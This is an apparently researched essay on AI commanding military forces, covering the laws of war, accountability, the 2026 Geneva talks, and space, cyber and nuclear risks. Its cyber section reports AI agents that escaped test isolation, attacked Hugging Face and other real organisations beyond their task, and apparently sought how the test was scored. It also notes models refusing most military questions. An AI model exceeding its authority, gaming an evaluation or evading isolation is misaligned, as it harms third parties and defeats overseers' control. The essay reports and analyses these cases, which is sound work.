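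- *Weapons review.* Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

*Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025) argues that this framework is inadequate for AI because its principles assume that people control the weapons. That is a reason to expect violations, but the law still applies to the machines. Existing rules prohibit sending a drone to hunt soldiers among farms if it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. Where no treaty covers a case, the Martens Clause, an old provision of humanitarian law, still protects people under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025) uses the clause to argue that governments should not treat the absence of a ban as permission.

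Rules that apply to a war can still fail to restrain it, as Bell's history of submarine warfare shows. Before the First World War, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was vulnerable, and in February 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. That May, a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,100 civilians. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 restated the old rules, but both Germany and the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War.

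The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules on submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific. This precedent is worrying for a war between two AI-led forces, because if both sides' machines broke the same rule for the same military reason, the victor would be reluctant to prosecute.

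### Judgements made during an attack

People can carry out some of these duties before the fighting starts, but others depend on facts that may change while a weapon is on its way.

| Duty | What people can do beforehand | What may remain during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Test the system and restrict its use | Nothing, unless the software changes after the review |
| Distinction | Limit the area and the types of target | Recognising that a soldier is surrendering or that a lorry carries civilians |
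| Proportionality | Set a limit on expected civilian harm | Comparing harm with military advantage as both change |
| Precautions | Choose the weapon and timing, and warn civilians | Calling off the attack |

Suppose a headquarters sends 30 drones to destroy an ammunition store on the edge of a town. At launch, its sensors show one watchman nearby. The flight takes 40 minutes, and after 25 minutes a bus full of passengers stops beside the store. If an officer is watching and can recall the drones, he has to decide whether the likely deaths would be excessive. If the enemy has jammed the link, either the drones' software makes that decision or the attack goes ahead regardless.

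Recognising the bus is a technical problem, and software may eventually do it better than a tired officer. Weighing civilian lives against ammunition is harder to automate because the treaty sets no ratio between them. The store might matter a great deal on the night before an enemy offensive and very little a week later. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, and Bell thinks this standard is harder to apply when an algorithm makes the decision. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, gives another difficult example, in which snipers fire from a block of flats where civilians still live.

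Engineers could program the drones not to attack if more than five civilians are within 100 metres. Whoever chose those numbers would have made the legal judgement in advance. The limit would be too strict in some situations and too loose in others, but a human commander could at least explain why he chose it.

The military advantage of destroying a bridge depends on whether the enemy needs it and on what the attacker's own army plans to do next. If an AI has planned the whole campaign, a person cannot judge whether the bridge is worth ten civilian lives without understanding the plan. An officer might approve every strike individually and still be relying on the AI's estimate of each target's military value.

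A government could not escape the duty to call off an attack by making sure nobody was watching. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so removing the observer might itself be a breach.

### Does the law require someone to be in control?

No article of Additional Protocol I expressly requires a person to approve each attack. In the JURIST commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the lawyer Elliot Winter quotes Tim McFarland of the University of Queensland, who finds no rule that necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines". Winter thinks most governments and scholars want closer supervision than that, and he would let operators intervene throughout an attack.

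He takes his main test from an April 2026 summary by the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. Under this test, states should keep such weapons within a responsible chain of command and a defined perimeter, and make sure people can anticipate the weapons' effects and deactivate the weapons in time. The weapons should not be able to change their mission parameters significantly.

A drone that searches one valley for tanks might meet all these conditions, but an AI commander would struggle with at least two, because directing a campaign means changing missions as the enemy reacts and moving forces to places nobody specified at the start. Restricting the AI to one plan in one area would make it safer but would prevent it from doing a general's job.

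The chair's summary is not law, and governments disagree about what such language means. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to control and human judgement in the expert group's report created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

Much older texts may be a bigger obstacle to an AI-led force. The Hague Regulations of 1907 gave militias and volunteer corps the rights of an army only if they met certain conditions, including being commanded by "a person responsible for his subordinates". Article 43 of Additional Protocol I defines a state's armed forces as those under a command responsible to that state for its subordinates' conduct, with an internal disciplinary system to enforce the law of war.

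The drafters were trying to distinguish armies from armed bands and were not thinking of machines. A government could formally satisfy Article 43 by keeping a general above the AI. But a general who could neither understand the AI's orders nor stop them would be a responsible commander in name only. No court has had to decide whether a force run that way meets the definition.

### When a commander answers for others

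Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of his subordinates' crimes if he should have prevented or punished them but did not. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make their commanders prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their control. Under Article 86, a superior does not escape responsibility for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or had information that should have led him to expect it, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it.

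The International Criminal Court (ICC) judges commanders under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created it. The prosecutor must prove that forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly. The prosecutor must also prove that he knew or should have known about the crime and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution. A civilian superior, such as a minister, is harder to convict because he must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly pointed to them.

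Command responsibility applies only when a human subordinate has committed a crime. The Rome Statute covers only natural persons and generally requires intent and knowledge. If an autonomous weapon destroys a hospital and no person intended or foresaw it, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The commander also can't discipline the weapon. Chang cites legal scholars who question whether command responsibility can apply to weapons with no human in the loop.

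The "should have known" standard is also hard to apply to software. A general who sees that a brigade is drunk, angry and looting can expect worse to follow, but a brittle AI may fail without any such warning signs.

An AI commander creates a different problem from an autonomous weapon, because it replaces the human superior. If human soldiers under an AI commander murdered prisoners, courts could try the soldiers. But the commander who should have trained them, noticed their conduct and punished them would be a program. A human officer would have to keep those duties, and would need to know what the troops were doing and have real authority over them.

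The case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita bears on how far a general can blame lost control. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced him to death because his troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines and he had failed to control them. His lawyers argued that American attacks had wrecked his communications. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand, although Justice Frank Murphy objected that the Americans were punishing Yamashita for disorganisation they had caused.

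Under that harsh standard, a general might be guilty if his machines went out of control because the enemy had jammed his orders. The Rome Statute is more lenient because it requires that he had effective control of his forces and at least should have known about their crimes. But a court might still ask whether he had prepared for jamming, since he chose to depend on machines that the enemy could cut off.

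### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias wrote of a "responsibility gap" for harm caused by machines that learn. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in his article "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many troops, and not because of a malfunction.

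Sparrow asked who could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly, and if it learns from experience, they could not have predicted the choice that led to a wrongful death. The commander ordered the mission, but the more autonomous the machine is, the less his order determines whom it kills. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each wrongful death, and concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical.

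The usual reply is that the commander accepted the risk. The American lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that a person can be responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions without controlling each engagement, because somebody decided to use it. If an officer releases a weapon that he knows can't recognise surrender into an area where soldiers are surrendering, he is plainly to blame for what happens. Sparrow accepts this for weapons with predictable faults, but his argument concerns machines so independent that nobody could have foreseen the particular wrong.

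Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answered him in 2016 by comparing autonomous weapons to bridges. An engineer cannot guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, so society sets a tolerable level of risk and blames those who exceed it. A government could likewise set a tolerable failure rate for autonomous weapons. Nobody would then be to blame for some wrongful deaths, but the people who set and enforced the standard would be responsible for the overall risk. This works only if someone can measure the failure rate, which is possible for a drone that has attacked thousands of tanks on a test range but much harder for an AI general that has never run a real campaign.

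Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, proposed in the same year that states should pay for serious harm from their autonomous weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. This would help victims and give governments a reason to buy safer machines. It would not satisfy Sparrow, because a state can pay compensation without holding any person responsible.

Riley's view that the general stays accountable is stricter than criminal law, since it presumably covers consequences he could not foresee. The rule is sensible for a profession, because a government can dismiss a general for losing an army without proving that he intended to lose it, but a criminal court that followed it would sometimes imprison someone for an accident.

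### One strike, from minister to programmer

Suppose State A has put an AI in command of a corps. The AI detects military radio signals from a school and concludes that the building is an enemy brigade headquarters. It orders a missile strike, and 80 people die. The building was a shelter, and its staff had been using old army radios.

The minister who approved the AI would be hard to convict. Under Article 28, a prosecutor would have to prove that his human subordinates committed a crime and that he knew of it or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. The prosecutor might have a case if he had read a report that the AI routinely bombed shelters and kept it in command anyway. The ICC can pursue ministers, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, its chief of the general staff, over missile attacks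 on Ukraine's electricity network. But prosecutors in that case alleged a deliberate campaign rather than a software error.

The legal position of the general who activated the AI depends largely on what its tests had shown. Suppose that in those tests, 2 per cent of the buildings it identified as headquarters were civilian. A court might well think a single strike reasonable, since it would have a 98 per cent chance of hitting the right kind of target. But if the AI ordered 500 such strikes, the general should expect about ten to hit civilian buildings, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 24,000.

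A court would probably look at each attack separately, and it might find the commander innocent in every case. Yet he knew that over the whole campaign the system would almost certainly kill civilians by mistake. Human generals accept similar odds when they approve thousands of artillery strikes, so foreseeable error alone can't be a crime. But if a second check would have halved the error rate and he refused it to save time, he may have breached the duty to take feasible precautions.

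The officer watching the AI's orders might have had 45 seconds to veto the strike, about as long as the Maven operator had to approve each target. If he ignored a clear warning that the building was a shelter, he might face prosecution. Otherwise, he would have made a mistake that almost anybody would make at that pace. He may still get most of the blame because he was the last person who could have stopped the missile. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone" because he takes the blame and protects the rest of the system, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

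The programmer is probably safest. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is generally liable only if she acted for the purpose of facilitating it, so careless programming is not enough. If she had hidden failed test results, national fraud or negligence laws might apply. Victims could try to sue her company, but in the United States contractors have a defence if they built a military product to reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about.

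State A itself has the weakest excuse. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the rules must pay compensation where the case demands it and is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so State A could hardly disown the missile. Compensation can still be hard to obtain. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

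After an honest error in a war between machines, the likely result is some compensation from the state, perhaps years later, and no convictions. Errors in wars between people often have the same result. In 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged none with a crime, because its investigators found that those involved had not known it was a hospital.

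The gap is more serious if the AI recognised the shelter and bombed it so that frightened civilians would block the roads. A human general who gave that order would be a war criminal. If no person intended or foresaw the AI's decision, it would look exactly like a war crime, but there might be no one to convict. States could narrow this gap by creating an offence of recklessly putting an unsafe machine in command, which would not require proof that a subordinate had committed a crime.

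### If only machines are destroyed

In the best version of Riley's war, two machine armies fight in a desert or on the open sea and no one dies. Much of humanitarian law would then have little effect, because it exists mainly to protect people. An enemy robot is a military objective, and destroying it needs no more justification than destroying a tank. Proportionality would rarely prevent an attack if there were no civilians or civilian property nearby.

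Some rules would still apply. The UN Charter would prohibit an aggressive invasion even if it were bloodless. Additional Protocol I would prohibit widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, and misuse of the flag of truce. It also bans perfidy, such as feigning surrender in order to attack, but only when the trick is used to kill, injure or capture an adversary, so tricking a robot might not count.

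There is a strong moral case for a war between machines. The fighting in Ukraine has killed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, many of them conscripts. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that a government should not order its soldiers to take lethal risks that a remotely controlled machine could take just as effectively. If both sides applied that principle until machines did all the fighting, they would lose only equipment. Even if nobody controlled it, a war without deaths might be better than a carefully commanded one that killed 100,000 people.

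The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. Herodotus tells how Sparta and Argos agreed, in about 546 BC, to settle a territorial dispute with a fight between 300 men from each side while the armies went home. By nightfall two Argives and one Spartan were alive. The Argives ran home to announce their victory, and the Spartan stayed to strip the enemy dead. Both cities claimed victory, and their full armies then fought a battle with heavy losses.

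A government that has lost its machines may have less reason to yield, since its soldiers and cities are intact. If it loses 10,000 drones in a week and its factories can build 10,000 a month, it can fight again three weeks later. To prevent that, the winner must bomb the factories or threaten something the government values more than drones.

The law would permit some of this. A drone factory is normally a military objective, and so may be a power station or data centre that an army depends on. The more an army relies on machines, the greater the military advantage of destroying what builds and runs them, and the more civilian harm an attacker could claim was proportionate. The attacker would still have to count the harm to workers in the factory and to hospital patients who need the electricity. Attacks meant mainly to terrorise civilians would remain illegal, but the winning side would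 be tempted to carry them out if the enemy army kept rebuilding itself.

A machine-only war would also require governments to keep people out of the way. Robots can destroy an opposing force, but somebody has to govern the land they capture, and residents may resist. Chang, like Simonetti and Tripodi, worries that leaders will fight more readily when fewer of their own people are at risk, so the two sides might start a war with machines that neither would have started with soldiers.

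A war fought only by machines is therefore most plausible when the stakes are small, such as in a dispute over an uninhabited island or a stretch of sea. Both governments might prefer to stop after losing some drones. When a government believes its survival is at stake, the war will probably continue after its machines are destroyed.

### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary devices, and ban blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol.

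Campaigners also took the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second in 2024 by 166 to 3. Neither started treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* announced that 163 states backed another resolution in October 2026. That vote took place in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Red Cross describes the text as a call to negotiate an instrument.

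Meanwhile, the CCW's expert group had been drafting possible elements of an agreement. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with this work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules.

They failed. Early on 21 November, after five days of talks in Geneva, the conference told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the experts are to recommend its legal form in 2028, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Existing humanitarian law still applies.

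Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal grew weaker. It began as a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol, then became one for a "framework protocol", and then one for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still included a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV, also says that the talks ended with a softened text and no commitment to binding rules.

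Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States also opposed a binding treaty, but according to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told *The Guardian* that the American delegation had looked for a compromise while Russia stalled. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. China, Ukraine and Iran were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, adds Israel to the opponents.

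The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Anews reports that it regretted the missed opportunity and urged governments to deliver what the 163 states had asked for. That number overstates support for a treaty, since only about 100 states backed binding rules in Geneva. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

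The supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not bind the armies most able to build an AI-led force.

### Texts that reach AI in command

The Geneva talks were about weapons, and an AI that plans a campaign may not count as one. The expert group's December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes its subject as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. An AI that sends orders to human gun crews would fall outside this description, even if it commanded the whole army. If the AI directly controlled thousands of armed drones, a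 lawyer could argue that it was one component of a very large weapon.

The expert group came closer to regulating headquarters software in September 2026. Its draft would have required a person to check AI-identified military targets before a strike. According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates removed that requirement during about 15 hours of amendments. The requirement covered only targeting, so an AI could still have chosen the campaign's objectives.

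The General Assembly has gone further, though only in non-binding texts. In December 2025 it voted 167 to 5 for a resolution on AI in the military domain that is broad enough to include AI in command (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The resolution arranged informal discussions among governments but set no limits. Russia and the United States voted against it. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States objected that it might lead to centralised global control of a critical technology. A separate resolution called for human control over nuclear command systems.

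The wording closest to Riley's concern is in a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It calls for armed forces to use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", but it has no legal force.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the treaty to review the legality of new "methods" of warfare as well as new weapons. Putting an AI in command of a corps could count as a new method, and these states would then have to review it beforehand. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises officers needs a review. Each government conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish the results under the article.

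## What would AI control of space, cyber and nuclear forces add?

An AI that controlled only an army could lose a campaign. If the AI also controlled satellites, computer networks and nuclear forces, a mistake could leave an enemy government unsure whether it was under nuclear attack. As far as outsiders know, no government had given an AI that much control by late 2026. But satellites already steer themselves, AI agents have broken into real organisations without permission, and nuclear powers have used automation in missile warning since the Cold War.

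### Satellites that steer themselves

Routine satellite flying is largely automatic. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low orbit, determine automatically when to dodge other objects. The company told American regulators that the satellites made about 144,000 such manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, roughly one every two minutes.

In *Agentic AI*, Armagno and Crider (2026) want the US Space Force to go further. Both are retired Space Force generals and partners in the consultancy Elara Nova. They recommend AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Each satellite would detect threats, coordinate its movements with its neighbours and help keep the network running under jamming or attack. People would still make the final decision on attacks. Armagno and Crider warn that China plans a network of 2,800 satellites that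 process data in orbit. One obstacle they mention is that some American commercial language models refused up to 98 per cent of military questions in one study.

Armagno and Crider write that milliseconds can decide the outcome in space. That may be true of jamming, but a missile launched from the ground takes several minutes to reach a satellite in low orbit and several hours to reach one at 36,000 kilometres, where many of the most important military satellites are. Software might have to move the targeted satellite at once. Dodging uses fuel but harms nobody, so it is a good task to automate. An officer would still usually have time to decide whether to retaliate.

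Weapons for retaliating in space already exist. On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the US Air Force secretary, announced that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons", but gave no details. *The space war conversation has dramatically changed* (Demarest, 2026) treats the admission as historic. A Space Force spokesperson said that space control can mean disrupting, degrading or destroying an enemy's capabilities, at the direction of senior commanders (*China warns of space war after US confirms on-orbit weapons*, Airforce Technology, 2026). China responded by warning of war in outer space, and Russia called for the complete demilitarisation of space.

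Losing satellite service would quickly affect armies on the ground. In July 2025 a software failure shut down Starlink for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, reported that it was down along the whole front. An AI-led force would probably depend on satellites even more than Ukraine's army does, because its headquarters would need constant data from distant sensors and a link back to its machines.

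### Golden Dome and the human decision

Missile defence offers the strongest case for automatic decisions in space. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack on the United States, now called Golden Dome. In its most ambitious form, interceptors in orbit would hit missiles while their engines were still burning. A long-range missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. Suppose they burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 45 seconds to detect and track the missile, and the interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds to decide whether to fire.

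In a large attack, a person or a machine would have to match hundreds of missiles with the interceptors able to reach them, while ignoring decoys and debris. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support the programme, conclude in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that nobody could decide on each shot separately.

On the day Meink spoke, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and could move towards more automation as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated, and what would happen if an enemy learned how to trigger the change. They searched the contracts awarded so far and found some for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none for the rules connecting a sensor to a weapon.

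Others, including Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argue that Golden Dome must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper, of the command that defends North American airspace, wants an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

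People can also die because a human hesitates. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. A hostile drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died. A faster system would have saved them only if it could also tell the two drones apart.

Golden Dome is still far from able to defend the country by itself. Its first large tests focused on command software and links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), and the Pentagon has not published the design. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that a first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing systems. This stage is meant to stop a limited attack by a country such as North Korea, or a surprise strike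 on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, will use technology that is not yet ready. Twelve companies had passed ground tests for space-based interceptors by August 2026, and flight tests are to begin in 2027.

Golden Dome's funding is uncertain. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system able to do everything Trump ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. In September the Senate majority leader thought Congress was unlikely to approve the next $18 billion. In November the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said the programme might not have enough funding, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*.

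If an orbital shield ever worked, it could still fire by mistake. Firing at a reflection would waste an interceptor, but a rocket carrying astronauts can look much like a missile in its first minutes, and an automatic shot might kill a foreign crew. Governments could announce their launches in advance, but if the software never fired at an announced launch, an attacker could easily get a missile through by announcing it as a space launch.

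Gopalaswamy and Dant's preferred model is Israel's civil defence command, which warns civilians within seconds of a radar detection, without waiting for human approval. The command wrote its rules beforehand and has rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. This is a good argument for writing rules early, but a false siren only sends people into shelters, and a mistaken attack could do far more harm.

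### Why a blinded satellite is alarming

American early-warning satellites detect the heat of missiles ranging from conventional ones aimed at an air base to nuclear ones aimed at American cities. Some communications satellites carry both ordinary military messages and nuclear orders. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this mixture "entanglement".

Suppose a country plans to hit an American air base in the Pacific with conventional missiles, and first dazzles the satellite that would warn the base. Officers in the United States then also lose part of their view of that country's nuclear missiles. They know somebody has blinded the satellite, but not why. A country preparing a nuclear attack would have good reason to begin the same way, perhaps before launching a decapitation strike, which aims to kill a government's leaders or cut them off before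 they can order a response.

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, the United States listed non-nuclear attacks on warning systems among the events that might lead it to consider using nuclear weapons.

An AI directing a conventional campaign might attack the satellite first, since blinding it would help every missile that followed. If the AI were told to judge targets only by their effect on the military balance, as in Husain's grid of force ratios, the satellite would look like an excellent choice. A human planner could make the same error, but a general can ask his nuclear specialists how the enemy will interpret the attack, and they may tell him to leave the satellite alone. An AI would consider the enemy's interpretation only if someone had included it in the instructions or the AI worked out for itself that it mattered.

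### AI agents that attack networks

AI has advanced furthest towards independent action in cyber operations. In DARPA's 2016 contest, machines attacked one another without human help, but on a simplified network. In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

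The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far such agents can get without human help. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring the network to taking it over, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But nobody was defending the network, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Mythos could take over a well-guarded military network.

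A commander might worry more about a model that attacks targets nobody asked it to attack. In September 2026, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, completed an attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had tested Astra before release, with its safeguards against hacking switched off.

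By then agents had done something similar to a real company. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

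The agents exceeded their authority together, which is an important kind of failure for anyone considering giving AI control of a force, even though this was not a war and no military commanded them. OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a military's agents attacked a foreign air force by mistake, the victim might have to respond while the government responsible was still sincerely denying responsibility.

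Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites.

These incidents show that capable companies can lose control of AI agents for days, which is relevant to the fear that AI might seize weapons against governments' wishes. They do not show an AI trying to take over a weapon, and taking over a missile force with separate networks and human crews would be much harder than breaking into a company.

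Cyberattacks spread easily even without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It also crippled companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems connected to a Viasat communications satellite. Ukraine's army lost service, and a German company lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines.

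Unlike NotPetya, which followed a fixed rule, an AI agent can choose where to go next. It might recognise a hospital and leave it alone, or it might enter systems nobody had considered. Defenders may not be able to tell whether an intruder has come to copy files or to shut down the network until the shutdown begins. *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (Tamburrini, 2023) includes AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command among the main nuclear risks of military AI.

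AI also helps defenders find flaws to repair. The American task force preparing Golden Dome for operations plans to have a first stage of cyber protection in place by the end of 2026, including software that looks for unusual activity, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*.

### From missile warning to launch

Before a government can respond to a nuclear attack, its sensors must detect the missiles, a leader must decide what to do, and the order must reach the people who launch the weapons. In the United States, satellites would probably detect the heat of the rockets within about a minute, and radars would pick up the missiles later. Officers would assess the evidence and call the president. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that, so the president might have ten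 minutes or less to decide. He would identify himself with a code, and the military would send a short encrypted order to the launch crews, who would check it and turn their keys.

*AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024) reports that nuclear powers already use older forms of AI in their command systems, but that today's deep learning would bring much larger problems. Older systems follow rules that an engineer wrote and can read, whereas deep-learning systems find their own patterns in examples, and there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack to train them on. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats, thinks AI could improve early warning and make communications more reliable.

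The best-known case of a person overruling an automated warning occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported an American missile, then four more. Relations with the United States were terrible, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

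Petrov later explained that he distrusted the new system, that ground radars showed nothing, and that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Some invented numbers illustrate the third reason. Suppose an American attack and a false alarm each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening that night. If the system would almost certainly detect a real attack, an alarm means about a 50 per cent chance that the missiles are real. If only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, that chance falls to about 1 per cent.

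A system trained only to recognise rocket flames would have stopped at 50 per cent. Petrov reached the lower figure because he knew something about war that was not in the satellite data. An engineer could have written the same rule into a program, which would have applied it with no risk of panic, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

Petrov had no authority to launch nuclear weapons, but he decided what his superiors would believe. An AI in his place could affect a nuclear decision in the same way.

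### Perimeter and the case for waiting

The Soviet Union automated more of the launch order than any other country is known to have done. In the mid-1980s it began operating Perimeter, a system intended to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, the leadership could switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the General Staff, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

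Soviet designers also considered the original "Dead Hand", a fully automatic version without the officers, but according to Yarynich, the leadership rejected it. SIPRI (2019), the Stockholm peace research institute, includes the Dead Hand among the Cold War's lessons for nuclear automation.

Perimeter may have made a hasty war less likely. A leader who fears that the first missile will kill him has a strong reason to launch as soon as he sees a warning, even one that may be false. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait for proof of an attack, knowing that his country would retaliate without him. The drawback was that the last decision might fall to a few isolated officers who had little information beyond what the system gave them.

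Automation could give leaders more time to decide. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that it can process warnings quickly, pass on leaders' wishes and ensure that crews carry out orders accurately. If software cut the assessment of a warning from four minutes to one, a president with ten minutes in total would have nine left instead of six. The president would gain nothing if the military used the saved minutes to demand an earlier decision.

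Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, also expects some benefit, because AI could correct human errors and biases when the danger is greatest. But he warns that AI's own limitations could increase the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

### Fast wars and fear of losing the arsenal

AI could turn a conventional war nuclear even if no nuclear system used it. Horowitz and colleagues argue that fighting at machine speed could cause unintended escalation, particularly if officers trust their software more than their own judgement (automation bias). If autonomous forces gave one side a large advantage in conventional war, the other side might rely more on nuclear weapons. Its leaders could feel pressure to use them early, before the enemy's fast-moving forces reached the launchers or cut off headquarters.

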